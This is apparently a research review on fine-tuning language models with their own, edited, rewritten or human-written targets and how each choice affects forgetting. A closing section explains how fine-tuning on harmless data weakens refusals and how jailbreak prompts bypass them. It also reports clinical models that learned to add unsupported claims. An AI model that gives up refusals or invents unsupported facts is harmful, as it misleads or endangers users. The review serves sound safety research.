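The researchers also tested whether SFT on another model's text harms the student by acting like random noise in the weights. They trained the student on a mix of its own answers, labelled "mode A" in the system prompt, and the teacher's, labelled "mode B". Afterwards, the student reasoned as well as before in mode A and did worse only in mode B, whereas noise would have harmed both. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, two Qwen students again did worse only in mode B, but Llama-70B got worse in both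 modes. The researchers suspect that Llama-70B couldn't easily distinguish its own text from that of its teacher, Llama-8B.

Their preferred explanation is that the student picks up reasoning habits that it isn't good at using, such as how to divide up a problem, what to check and how to format its working. Qwen models, for example, normally lay out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped doing so after training on Llama-8B's chat answers.

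Several tests support this:

- A little further training on chat answers that the student had written before the damage usually restored most of its performance, though none of those answers concerned the test problems.
- Starting a damaged Qwen model's solution with text from the original Qwen model improved its results. The same text helped Llama models much less, so it wasn't just giving away part of the solution.
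- Two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace lost less when the researchers trained them without traces and tested them with traces. The training never touched the way they wrote their traces.
- Putting ten examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training, then removing them for the test, reduced the damage in some students. With those examples present, a student has less need to change its default style. Examples written by a Qwen model instead of the teacher never helped.

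The recovery shows convincingly that most of the ability was still there. Sampling up to 64 answers to each Olympiad problem also narrowed the gap between the damaged and original models, but didn't close it. The recovery is weaker evidence for the role of style, because training a model on its old answers could undo many kinds of change. The test that started solutions with the original model's text gives more specific evidence, but all of these tests are indirect, and the researchers consider each one weak.

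"Reasoning style" is also hard to define. In another experiment, the researchers told models to answer chat prompts like a pirate, then trained them on those answers without the instruction. This did little or no damage outside IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate speech. A pirate voice is a big change of style in the everyday sense, so the hypothesis fits this result only if "style" means the steps of the reasoning rather than its vocabulary. But then it's less clear why formatting should count. Without a way to measure style before training, researchers can't use the hypothesis to predict which teacher will cause harm.

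### When a model's own text isn't typical of it

A text can have high perplexity just because it is varied. That was probably the case for the lists of numbers, since almost any number can come next. If so, the number-list experiment rules out high perplexity alone as the cause of the damage, but not a mismatch between the text and the model.

Zhang and colleagues propose a score that separates mismatch from variety. For each token they compute

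φ = log p + H

where p is the probability the model gives the token and H is the entropy of its whole prediction at that position. Entropy is the average of −log p over the model's own samples, so φ averages zero on text sampled from the model.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01, so log p is −4.61. If the model assigns equal probability to 100 tokens, H is 4.61 and φ is 0, so the token is not unusual. If the model gives another token a probability of 0.99, H is only 0.06 and φ is −4.55. Perplexity doesn't distinguish the two cases because it depends only on log p.

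Zhang and colleagues compared datasets with models' own samples and found that most tokens looked much the same in both. A few tokens with very low scores accounted for the mismatch. The researchers suggest that most words in a sentence follow from its grammar and subject, while differences in style appear at a few points such as conjunctions and transitions. This could be why average perplexity predicts damage poorly, since a few badly mismatched tokens may barely change the average.

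The same score shows that models sometimes write text they wouldn't normally produce. Zhang and colleagues gave models a question, its reference answer and an example of the desired style, and asked them to write a solution. The scores showed that the solutions didn't match each model's normal distribution, though people would probably have taken them for the model's usual work. The wording had been influenced by the reference answer, which the model wouldn't have when it was later used.

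This limits how much such text can help. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept a model's own solution when it was correct and used this kind of rewriting for the rest. The Qwen Instruct model's competition score rose from 33.5% to 35.1%, whereas training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions lowered it to 30.1%. Rewriting also avoided the damage to the reasoning model, but that model had the most specialised style and barely improved, from 43.6% to 43.7%.

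### Where the explanations conflict

Perplexity predicted learning well in the 2024 experiments by Ren and colleagues, which compared different wordings of the same answers and measured how well the student learned the task. It predicted damage badly in the 2026 experiments with Alpaca's prompts, which compared different teachers, and even different kinds of text, and measured abilities that the training didn't target. These differences help reconcile the results. A developer choosing between two paraphrases could reasonably pick the more predictable one, but the same rule would be unreliable for choosing between teachers.

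The KL and reasoning-style explanations conflict more seriously. A model that has learned to talk like a pirate gives very different answers to ordinary chat prompts, so its KL divergence on those prompts should be large. Shenfeld and colleagues' account would then predict considerable forgetting, yet the pirate models could still do mathematics. The "mode" experiment raises a similar problem, because the student changed a lot in one mode and kept its abilities in the other. Nobody has reported KL figures for these models, so the results don't directly refute the KL account, but they suggest that forgetting depends on what changes as well as how much.

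The style hypothesis can't easily explain why the Princeton models forgot so much after training on their own correct answers, which should have been entirely familiar to them. The two sets of results also conflict on self-generated targets, since training on a model's own answers did little damage in the Alpaca-prompt experiments.

The most obvious difference is the training data. Alpaca's prompts cover a broad range of requests, while each Princeton model was trained on thousands of examples of a single task, filtered for correctness. Such narrow training may teach a model to treat every prompt like the new task. Learning rates also matter, and the Princeton researchers used rates twenty times higher for their small models than for their large ones. Either factor could cause forgetting even if a model trained only on answers it had written itself.

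A theory by Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, could explain why no single measure of distance reliably predicts forgetting. They treat reasoning as a route through a network of steps. Most steps are routine and can go several ways, while a few are decisive. SFT on a fixed solution trains every step, including routine ones where the model's old choice was fine. If an old task relied on a different choice at the same step, SFT gradually drives the probability of the old route towards zero. Old routes that don't conflict with the new ones survive. On this view, forgetting depends on where the new targets conflict with the choices old tasks rely on, which can't be determined from average perplexity or total KL.

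They contrast this with self-distillation on text sampled throughout training, where a hint identifies only the decisive steps. Training then changes the model's choices at those steps but not its routine ones, so any routine mistakes remain, whereas SFT can correct them.

In a small test, Uemura and Suzuki trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then on probability. During the probability training, SFT sharply reduced the model's algebra performance, while self-distillation preserved it. But the proof that self-distillation prevents forgetting rests on strong assumptions, including that old and new tasks never require different choices at a decisive step. That rules out one of the more obvious ways a new skill could interfere with an old one.

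## Should model text be edited or left as sampled?

Filtering leaves each surviving answer exactly as the model wrote it. Developers can also change the text before training, by anything from one corrected number to a completely new answer. The main options, roughly in order of how much they alter, are:

| Option | What happens to the text | Where new information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or discard | Answers that fail a check are dropped and the rest stay the same | The check |
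| Correct a few words | A stronger model fixes the mistakes and leaves the rest alone | The stronger model |
| Rewrite a reference answer | The model in training restates someone else's answer | The reference answer |
| Critique and revise | A model or person lists an answer's faults, then writes a new version | The critique |
| Edit by hand | A person changes whatever they think needs changing | The person |

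The order is only approximate, since a person may change one word or all of them.

### Why small edits matter

Suppose a model samples a 100-token answer with an average loss of 0.3 per token, for a total of 30. An editor replaces three of the tokens with ones the model gives a probability of 0.001. Each new token has a loss of −log 0.001, which is 6.9, so the three add up to 20.7. The other 97 tokens still contribute 29.1. The edited tokens are 3% of the answer but account for about 42% of the loss.

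Perplexity barely shows this. It rises from 1.35 to 1.65, so the edited answer still looks like very familiar text.

The 42% figure probably understates the influence of the edits. Across a large dataset, the gradients from sampled tokens mostly cancel, but those from consistent edits don't. The calculation also assumes that the other 97 tokens keep their old probabilities, but an edit changes the context for every token after it. If an editor changes a 12 to a 14 and leaves a later line that multiplies 12 by 3, that line is now wrong and less probable under the model.

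This concentration is useful when the edit corrects an error, because training then has the most effect on the step the model got wrong. It is wasteful when the edit only changes the style. If an editor replaces "so" with "consequently", the loss pushes the model towards "consequently" as strongly as it would towards a corrected sum. Training on many such edits teaches the model the editor's style, which helps only if the developer wants that style.

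### Correcting only the mistakes

Ren and colleagues tested an approach they call "minimal change", in which Mistral or Llama first answered each training question. Correct answers went into the dataset unchanged. GPT-4 was given two or three worked examples and told to fix each wrong answer by copying the correct parts and changing as little as possible of the rest.

The table compares the results with two alternatives from the same paper: training on GPT-4's own answers and, for Mistral, training only on its correct samples. The last two columns are programming tests, and all figures are percentages.

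| | GSM8K | Algebra | ECQA | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, correct samples only | 44.9 | 25.7 | 58.6 | – | – |
| Mistral, corrected samples | 56.2 | 31.4 | 69.9 | 35.4 | 40.9 |
| Mistral, GPT-4's answers | 59.7 | 30.2 | 72.2 | 35.4 | 36.5 |
| Llama, corrected samples | 43.3 | 16.6 | 64.9 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| Llama, GPT-4's answers | 42.8 | 15.0 | 65.6 | 20.0 | 15.8 |

Training on corrected samples worked about as well as training on GPT-4's answers and much better than training on correct samples alone. Mistral's average perplexity was also lower on the corrected samples, at 2.47 compared with 3.81 on GPT-4's answers.

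It's less clear that the text had to be the student's own. Training each model on corrected versions of the other model's answers gave similar scores. A model's own corrected answers won only six of the ten comparisons, mostly by small margins. The edits may not have been quite minimal either. The corrected answers averaged 134 tokens and Mistral's originals 153, so GPT-4 seems to have cut text as well as fixing it.

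The method needs an editor that can follow the whole solution. Ren and colleagues report that even GPT-4 often failed to correct an answer properly, so some targets remained wrong. A developer with access to such a capable model could train on its answers instead, with little loss in performance on these tests.

### Letting the model rewrite a reference answer

A developer who already has good answers can have the model put them into its own words, without needing a stronger model. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, do this in four steps:

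1. Give a frozen copy of the model the task and the reference answer. The template tells the copy to use the reference "as a guide" and write its own response.
2. Check the rewrite with a simple rule. For mathematics, this means extracting the final answer and comparing it with the one in the reference.
3. Use the rewrite as the target if it passes. Otherwise, keep the reference answer unchanged.
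4. Train the model on the task and the chosen target, without the template or the reference in the prompt.

This method is called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) and produces a fixed dataset before training. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues gave the same name to their 2026 method, which instead samples from the student throughout training.

Yang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-chat on software tool calls (OpenFunctions), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) or programming exercises (MagiCoder), with up to 2,000 examples from the larger datasets. The table shows each model's score on all three kinds of task, with HumanEval as the programming test.

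| Training data | Tool calls | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| Tool calls, reference answers | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| Tool calls, rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| Mathematics, reference answers | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Mathematics, rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| Programming, reference answers | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Programming, rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

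Rewriting helped on the new task in two cases out of three. The third was a near tie, because the 0.6-point difference on HumanEval is one problem out of 164. Rewriting also reduced forgetting in five of the six off-task comparisons and made no difference in the other. But it didn't always prevent forgetting, as training on rewritten programming answers still cut the tool-call score from 19.6% to 8.0%.

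The effect on general chat was much bigger. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time. Training on GSM8K's reference answers cut this to 23%, while training on the rewrites left it almost unchanged at 67%. GSM8K's solutions are terse, so the model trained on them may have learned to answer everything tersely. Rewriting also preserved more of the model's safety behaviour.

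Yang and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten answers in the training data, and forgetting fell as the share rose. Changing the template to "Refer to the reference answer" made little difference. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, rewriting barely affected the mathematics score (35.0% against 34.9%) but still reduced forgetting. On the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on rewritten answers scored about a point higher on tool calls than training on the reference answers, and performance on other tasks fell somewhat less.

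Rewriting requires the model to understand the reference. Ren and colleagues had Mistral rewrite human-written solutions, with two of its own correct answers as examples of the style. Its rewrites reached the right final answer on 91% of the common-sense questions and 74% of GSM8K, but only 24% of the algebra, even though it had just been shown the solutions. Training on the correct rewrites gave 51.0% on GSM8K, compared with 43.4% for all the human answers. On algebra, the few correct rewrites gave 19.6%, compared with 17.4% for human answers to the same questions. Llama-2-13B-chat often couldn't follow the rewriting instructions.

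### Re-solving only the problems the model fails

There's no obvious reason to show a model the expert's solution to a problem it can already solve, so Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, use that solution only when the model fails, much as Gupta and colleagues did. The model makes ten attempts at each problem, and one correct attempt, chosen at random, becomes the target. If all ten fail, the model gets ten more attempts, this time rewriting the expert's solution, with a prompt to learn from it and then solve the problem in its own way. If those fail too, the expert's solution becomes the target.

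They applied this to about 48,000 mathematics problems.

| Source of the target | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Solved unaided | 28,752 | 26,947 |
| Solved after seeing the solution | 11,620 | 16,335 |
| Expert's solution | 7,634 | 4,719 |

Ordinary SFT on the expert solutions raised Qwen's average on five mathematics tests from 21.7% to 23.2%, while SFT on the mixture raised it to 30.3%. Llama's average fell from 15.4% to 11.4% with the expert solutions but rose to 19.1% with the mixture.

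The re-solved answers were much less probable under the models than the unaided ones. On the problems Qwen could solve unaided, the expert solutions had an average log-probability of −184 and its own answers −83. On the problems where it needed help, the expert solutions averaged −281 and its re-solved answers −259. These log-probabilities are summed over whole answers, so they also depend on length. Seeing the expert solution evidently made the models' wording more like it.

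Even so, the re-solved answers were useful. An ablation on Qwen replaced the expert solutions in stages, using a modified loss called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). The average was 36.6% with expert solutions throughout, 38.8% with the unaided answers where available, and 38.4% with only the re-solved answers, although there were far fewer of them. Using both the unaided and re-solved answers gave 42.0%. Much of that gain came from two small sets of competition problems, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

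DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. In the 100-token example, this reduces an edited token's loss from 6.9 to 0.007. If the other tokens all have the same probability, the three edits' share of the total loss falls from 42% to about 0.1%. This protects the model from unfamiliar wording, but the model would also learn little from corrections. A developer who has paid for careful minimal edits probably shouldn't use such a loss.

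### Training a model to rewrite

A restated answer may differ from what the model would write without the reference in its prompt, as Zhang and colleagues' mismatch score also showed.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, use reinforcement learning to train a rewriter that addresses this directly. The rewriter is a frozen copy of the model with trainable LoRA weights added. It produces ten rewrites of each reference answer, and each gets the reward

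r = c × (1 + a·d + b·v)

where a and b are fixed weights and the other terms are:

- c is 1 if the rewrite is correct and 0 otherwise. A simple rule checks the final answer, and DeepSeek-V3.2 then judges the reasoning.
- d is higher when the frozen copy finds the rewrite predictable given only the question. The reference and the rewriting instructions are absent when the copy computes this.
- v is higher when the rewrite differs in meaning from the other correct ones, which discourages the rewriter from using one formula for everything.

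After training, the rewriter restates each reference answer once. If a rewrite fails the correctness check, the original answer replaces it, as in the method of Yang and colleagues.

The table compares these methods on the same problems. Each cell gives the average score on mathematics, followed by the average on general tests.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4, 27.3 | 18.9, 45.2 | 10.6, 40.5 |
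| Reference answers | 15.4, 22.6 | 21.8, 37.3 | 15.4, 32.8 |
| Yang and colleagues' rewriting | 13.8, 23.8 | 19.8, 40.3 | 13.8, 35.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues' re-solving | 12.9, 24.4 | 20.3, 40.4 | 14.6, 34.4 |
| Trained rewriter | 15.1, 25.9 | 21.1, 43.2 | 16.5, 37.6 |

Both earlier methods reduced forgetting here, but the models learned less mathematics from them than from the reference answers. The methods' original papers had reported better mathematics scores than ordinary SFT. The experiments differ in models, problems and training settings, so the cause of the different results is unclear, but rewriting evidently doesn't reliably improve learning. The evidence that it reduces forgetting is stronger, because forgetting fell for all three models here and in the 2024 results.

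The trained rewriter balanced learning and forgetting better. With its text as targets, the Llama models learned nearly as much as with ordinary SFT and Mistral learned more, while the models forgot less than half as much. Without the predictability reward, the 3B model's general score was 39.4 instead of 43.2, slightly worse than with the untrained rewriting methods.

However, training the rewriter for the 3B model took about 38 GPU-hours, while producing the rewrites and fine-tuning on them took about 7. A developer can reuse the rewriter on several datasets, because one trained on mathematics also worked well on logic and medical questions for the same model. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the rewriter was trained on another 50,000 mathematics problems with feedback from DeepSeek-V3.2 and may have become better at mathematics than the frozen copy it started from. Nobody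 has checked DeepSeek's judgements of the reasoning against human ones.

### Critique and revision

In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI made critique and revision a prominent way to produce targets without people writing them. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle, and revises the answer in response. It can repeat the last two steps before developers train it on the revised answers. Unlike rewriting a reference, this method starts without a good answer, so the model has to be better at finding faults than at avoiding them.

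In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) studied how to use human-written critiques and revisions. They collected about 1,000 answers, roughly a quarter written by people and the rest by fairly weak models. Annotators scored each answer, listed its good and bad points, and wrote a revision that made only the changes needed to address their critique.

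One question was why hydrogen peroxide comes in coloured bottles. The original answer said that the chemical breaks down in light and heat, but didn't mention the bottle. The revision explained that dark brown glass keeps out the light, then discussed the chemical's uses and the importance of proper storage. It was several times longer and kept almost none of the original wording. So a revision can effectively be a new answer, even when the instructions ask for limited changes.

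Jin and colleagues trained models on three versions of the data: the revised answer alone, the original followed by the revision, and the original followed by the critique and then the revision. They compared the final answers on 486 prompts.

| Comparison | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original and revision, against revision alone | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| Original, critique and revision, against revision alone | 64.0% | 70.0% |
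| Original, critique and revision, against original and revision | 54.0% | 56.9% |

Showing the model what had changed worked better than showing it only the result. But when tested, the models trained on the longer sequences also wrote a draft, and in one case a critique, before their final answers, which probably accounts for some of their advantage. Most developers want a model that answers directly, and this experiment doesn't show whether revised answers are better training targets for such a model than the originals.

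### Edits made by people

NVIDIA collected human edits on a larger scale for *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Three to five people commented on each model response, and a separate group edited it using the three comments that agreed most. NVIDIA left out responses that most commenters called perfect, since they needed no editing, and those that most called not helpful at all, since they needed replacing. This produced 14,461 edited responses.

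Early on, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they personally disliked. These edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, while good edits of the same responses lengthened them by about 33. NVIDIA suggests that deleting text was less work than writing it.

NVIDIA used the edits to train a separate model that edits other models' responses. After SFT, this model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults. Human editors keep most of the original text, particularly at the beginning, so the model can get a low loss on most tokens by copying the draft from its prompt. Reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained to prefer good edits to bad or missing ones, stopped the model from returning responses unchanged.

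Supervised fine-tuning on the system's output also raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on Arena Hard, a test in which another model judges answers to difficult chat prompts, from 62.4 to 88.8. But those targets started as answers from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which already scored 85.0, so much of the gain could have come from copying a better model. Training Nemotron on the edited versions of its own answers raised its score to 88.4. That gain also reflects selection, because the system generated several answers to each prompt and used a model to choose the best.

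A human edit can also be correct and still be a bad training target. For example, a doctor correcting a model's draft note may add a test result that the model hasn't seen. A model trained on the edited note can't learn to work out the result, but it may learn that similar notes should include one and make it up.

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 45% of 30,000 clinician-edited notes from a commercial product contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. Those notes are private, so the researchers built a substitute from public hospital records. Three open models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the clinician's original summary. The edits used in training were therefore simulated, although nurse practitioners checked 25 of them and found them all reasonable.

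The table gives scores before and after training on the raw edited summaries. The first row measures how well the medical terms match those in the clinician's summary, and the second rates accuracy against the patient's notes on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with clinician's terms | 0.229, 0.359 | 0.253, 0.380 | 0.290, 0.363 |
| Accuracy against the notes | 2.32, 2.14 | 3.39, 1.94 | 2.92, 1.95 |

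The summaries looked more like a clinician's but contained more unsupported claims. Anyone who measured only how closely they matched the clinician's summary would have thought the training had succeeded.

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 split each revision into individual edits and undo those that the notes didn't support. Training on the filtered summaries kept most of the improvement in the match and largely preserved accuracy. Removing more of the unsupported edits steadily improved accuracy. In a small comparison of 10 hospital stays, nurse practitioners judged the original model's summary more faithful to the notes than that of the model trained on unfiltered edits in 80% of cases. They judged the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful as the original in 90%.

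GPT-5.5's labels for edits to Gemma's drafts agreed with clinicians' about 78% of the time, so a fairly rough filter was enough. A stricter filter also removed edits that seemed to reflect personal taste, but it lost some of the improvement in the match. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on only 52% of the labels for personal taste.

### Is editing worth the disruption?

The best argument for leaving model text unedited is that a model's own accepted answers are the closest possible targets to its existing behaviour. Editing moves the targets further from that behaviour, can introduce mistakes, and may add information the model won't have when it answers users. If the model already answers a question well, editing its answer has little benefit.

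Filtering alone can't teach the model an answer it never gives. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen failed all ten attempts at 40% of the problems and Llama at 44%. A filtered dataset would have left out those problems, which were probably the ones the models could learn the most from. After seeing the expert's solution, Qwen solved 60% of the problems it had failed and Llama 78%. With more attempts, the models would have solved some of these problems without help, but each further success would have taken more attempts than the last.

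These arguments are reasonably compatible. A developer can keep correct samples as they are and change only the failures, as long as the model could have worked out the new content from the prompt. For example, it could have worked out a corrected calculation, but not a test result it hadn't seen. Current evidence suggests that training on this mixture causes less forgetting than training on reference answers, but the evidence conflicts on whether it helps the model learn more.

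None of these experiments fully isolates the effect of an edit. That would require training one copy of a model on a set of samples and another on the same samples after editing. Ren and colleagues' comparison comes close, but their unedited set left out the questions Mistral had failed, so the edited set had more questions as well as corrections. Yang and colleagues hold the questions fixed, but they compare a reference answer with its rewrite, so their experiment tests a change of wording rather than the correction of a sample.

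The clinical study comes closest, because Jeong and colleagues undid particular edits and left the rest of each target unchanged. The result is good evidence that unsupported edits cause unsupported claims. It is weaker evidence on whether the remaining edits were worth making, because they compared the trained model with the untrained one, not with one trained on its own unedited drafts. In theory, training a model on its own unedited samples should change its behavior little, but Thinking Machines Lab found that it can do damage.

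## Does ordinary fine-tuning weaken refusals, and does the source matter?

Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes an assistant more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when nothing in the data concerns refusal. The source of the targets affects how much refusals weaken, but human-written targets don't consistently weaken them more or less than synthetic ones.

### Where do refusals come from?

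Researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only after pretraining. In 2024, researchers tested this by giving 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions and the chat models refused 90%. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", so they may have missed some of the base models' refusals.

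They also computed a "refusal direction", the difference between each model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this direction to the base models' activations raised their refusal rate to over 88%. A direction taken from the chat version also worked. This suggests that chat training mostly strengthens a mechanism that pretraining has already produced, at least in the Qwen and Gemma models. The evidence for LLaMA 1 was less clear.

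Critics questioned whether these were base models in the usual sense. Qwen and Gemma were trained after ChatGPT's release, so their pretraining data may contain ChatGPT's refusals. The Qwen team says it used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text for Qwen2, a later version, and also included instruction data. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data.

LLaMA 1 is a better test because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the requests, but more bluntly than its chat version, which gave long moral explanations. Pythia, another older model, refused only 13% with a plain template and 100% when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant. Chatbot text therefore doesn't seem necessary for refusals, though it may explain why newer base models refuse in an assistant's style. A refusal is simply a plausible way to continue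 a text in which an assistant receives a harmful request. (With only three models tested, 48% isn't a reliable estimate for base models in general.)

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) suggests that SFT can produce most of the safety behavior that a model doesn't get from pretraining. Researchers used Gemini's own data to run SFT on versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. They then compared these with the production models, which also go through stages such as RL, on tests that included over-refusal, unsafe responses, alignment dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The two versions of each model had "remarkably similar" results, which surprised the researchers.

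Google DeepMind warns against applying this result to other model families and says it may change in future versions of Gemini. One reader pointed out that the experiment also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because it has no comparison with the models before SFT. Another reader suggested that Google's safety RL might be ineffective, in which case the result would be weak evidence about RL elsewhere. The post also doesn't identify who or what wrote the SFT targets.

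### The discovery that harmless data can do harm

If SFT can give a model much of its safety behaviour, more SFT could plausibly remove some of it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that this can happen by accident. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one epoch on Alpaca or Dolly, then gave them 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of responses that received the worst score before and after training.

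| | Alpaca (synthetic) | Dolly (human-written) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5, 31.8 | 4.5, 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3, 16.1 | 0.6, 12.1 |

(The starting figures differ between datasets because each used its own system prompt.)

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more epochs didn't necessarily do so. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected, which may mean that the original safety training covered them less well.

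Newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on grade-school mathematics, though training on harmful data reduced safety more. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, trained four models on five ordinary tasks, after which a guard model classified 45.5% of Mistral 7B's responses to harmful prompts as unsafe, but only about 1% of OLMo 2's. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report that models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% after training on just 100 harmless examples.

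### Why would harmless examples weaken refusals?

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. The model may simply forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to decline. Researchers have since proposed more specific mechanisms, several of which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises:

- Safety training may mostly change the first few tokens of an answer. If later training makes a compliant opening more likely, little else prevents a harmful answer.
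- Refusals may depend on a small set of weights, which training for another purpose can easily disturb.
- Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, so a model may tend to return to its earlier behaviour when training resumes.
- Fine-tuning data that resembles the safety data, or has certain features in its content, may override what the model learned from the safety data.

Fine-tuning can damage safety without a few unusual examples that push the weights in a direction that conflicts with it, although such examples are another popular explanation for the damage. Guo and colleagues trained on the examples that conflicted most, those that conflicted least, and a random selection, and all three sets damaged safety to a similar degree. Conflict may still make the damage worse in some datasets.

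They argue instead that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. To test this, they decoded the model's internal state after each layer, as if it were about to choose the first token of its answer, and compared the scores of typical refusal and compliance tokens. Before fine-tuning, the refusal score was higher in the late layers. Afterwards, it still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. In an invented example, scores of 8 for refusal and 6 for compliance might become 7 and 10, so the model would comply even though the refusal score had barely changed.

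The ease of repair supports this account. A few safety examples restored refusals. Starting the model's answer with fixed refusal-style text halved the rate of harmful responses without changing any weights, even though such text can't teach the model which requests are harmful.

The evidence about where the failure occurs is less convincing. Guo and colleagues swapped internal states between the models before and after fine-tuning and found that the final layer had the dominant effect. But the final layer feeds almost directly into the output, so replacing its state should change the answer no matter where the problem began. They also measured how sensitive the right answer's probability was to small changes in the weights. In part of the final layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2 times for refusals but only 1.2 times for science questions. That fits their account, but they measured it after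 training, so the increase may be a result of the damage rather than its cause.

If a random sample of harmless examples does as much damage as the most conflicting ones, as their findings suggest, filtering out the conflicting examples won't help much. *DataShield* (2026) instead scores each example by how far it shifts the model along an internal "compliance direction". The developer can then remove the highest-scoring examples before training.

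### Human-written or synthetic targets?

Yang and colleagues measured refusals in Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning it on several datasets, using either the original targets or versions the model had restated in its own words. They tested harmful instructions alone and with adversarial text meant to bypass refusals. Before this fine-tuning, the model gave safe responses to 99.8% of the plain prompts and 88.9% of the adversarial ones. The table shows the percentages after training on the original targets, then on the rewritten ones.

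| Dataset | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (human-written) | 81.7, 96.4 | 26.5, 72.7 |
| LIMA (mostly human-written) | 81.4, 94.4 | 58.1, 78.1 |
| Alpaca (synthetic) | 86.5, 96.2 | 52.7, 86.2 |
| OpenHermes (mostly from GPT-4) | 91.5, 96.0 | 61.5, 87.5 |

Rewriting helped in every case, often by a lot. The difference between human-written and synthetic targets is less clear. Dolly did the most damage on adversarial prompts, but LIMA did slightly less than Alpaca. The number of examples doesn't explain the order either, since OpenHermes did the least damage with 20,000 examples, while Dolly and Alpaca had 2,000 each. OpenHermes's creators had also removed refusals from it, so it can't have limited the damage by showing the model how to refuse.

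The safety ranking on adversarial prompts does match the ranking by chat quality. After training on the original targets, AlpacaEval win rates were 22% for Dolly, 28% for Alpaca, 41% for LIMA and 65% for OpenHermes, compared with 66% before training. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but the match would make sense if refusals and chat quality both decline when training moves a model away from its usual way of answering.

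These results conflict with those of Qi and colleagues, who found that Alpaca did more harm than Dolly to the same Llama model. The two experiments used different amounts of data and different training methods, but the scoring may matter more. Yang and colleagues searched each response for refusal phrases, so a useless answer without such a phrase would count as unsafe. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and it gave the worst score only to the most harmful answers. Dolly's human-written targets are short, and a model trained on them might stop refusing without giving very useful answers. Such a model would look much less safe under the keyword search than under GPT-4's scoring. The keyword search may also favour rewritten targets, if they help the model keep the exact refusal phrases.

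### Does it help to use several teachers?

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, ran a cleaner comparison by using the same Dolly prompts in every training set. One set kept the human answers, another had answers from a single Llama 3.1 model, and a third had answers from four different models. They made both kinds of synthetic set with small, medium and large generators, then used LoRA to train the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct. In some runs, the 8B model trained on its own answers, so the targets were self-generated.

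As expected, the sources differed in predictability. For the 8B model, median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from other small models and 7.04 on human answers. The synthetic answers were also about three times as long as the human answers and less varied in wording.

The researchers then gave the trained models harmful questions, alone or combined with jailbreak prompts. A 70B Llama model scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and, separately, for quality. The researchers paid particular attention to the "danger zone", their name for responses that scored at least 4 on both, because a fluent and detailed answer is more useful to someone planning harm than an incoherent one.

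Most responses to the plain questions were good and fairly harmless. The main exceptions came from the models trained on human answers, which gave some harmful, low-quality responses. With jailbreak prompts, 39.4% of all responses from the 8B models fell in the danger zone, and the version trained on its own answers produced 36.3% of these. If all four versions, including the untrained one, answered the same number of prompts, about 57% of that version's responses were in the danger zone.

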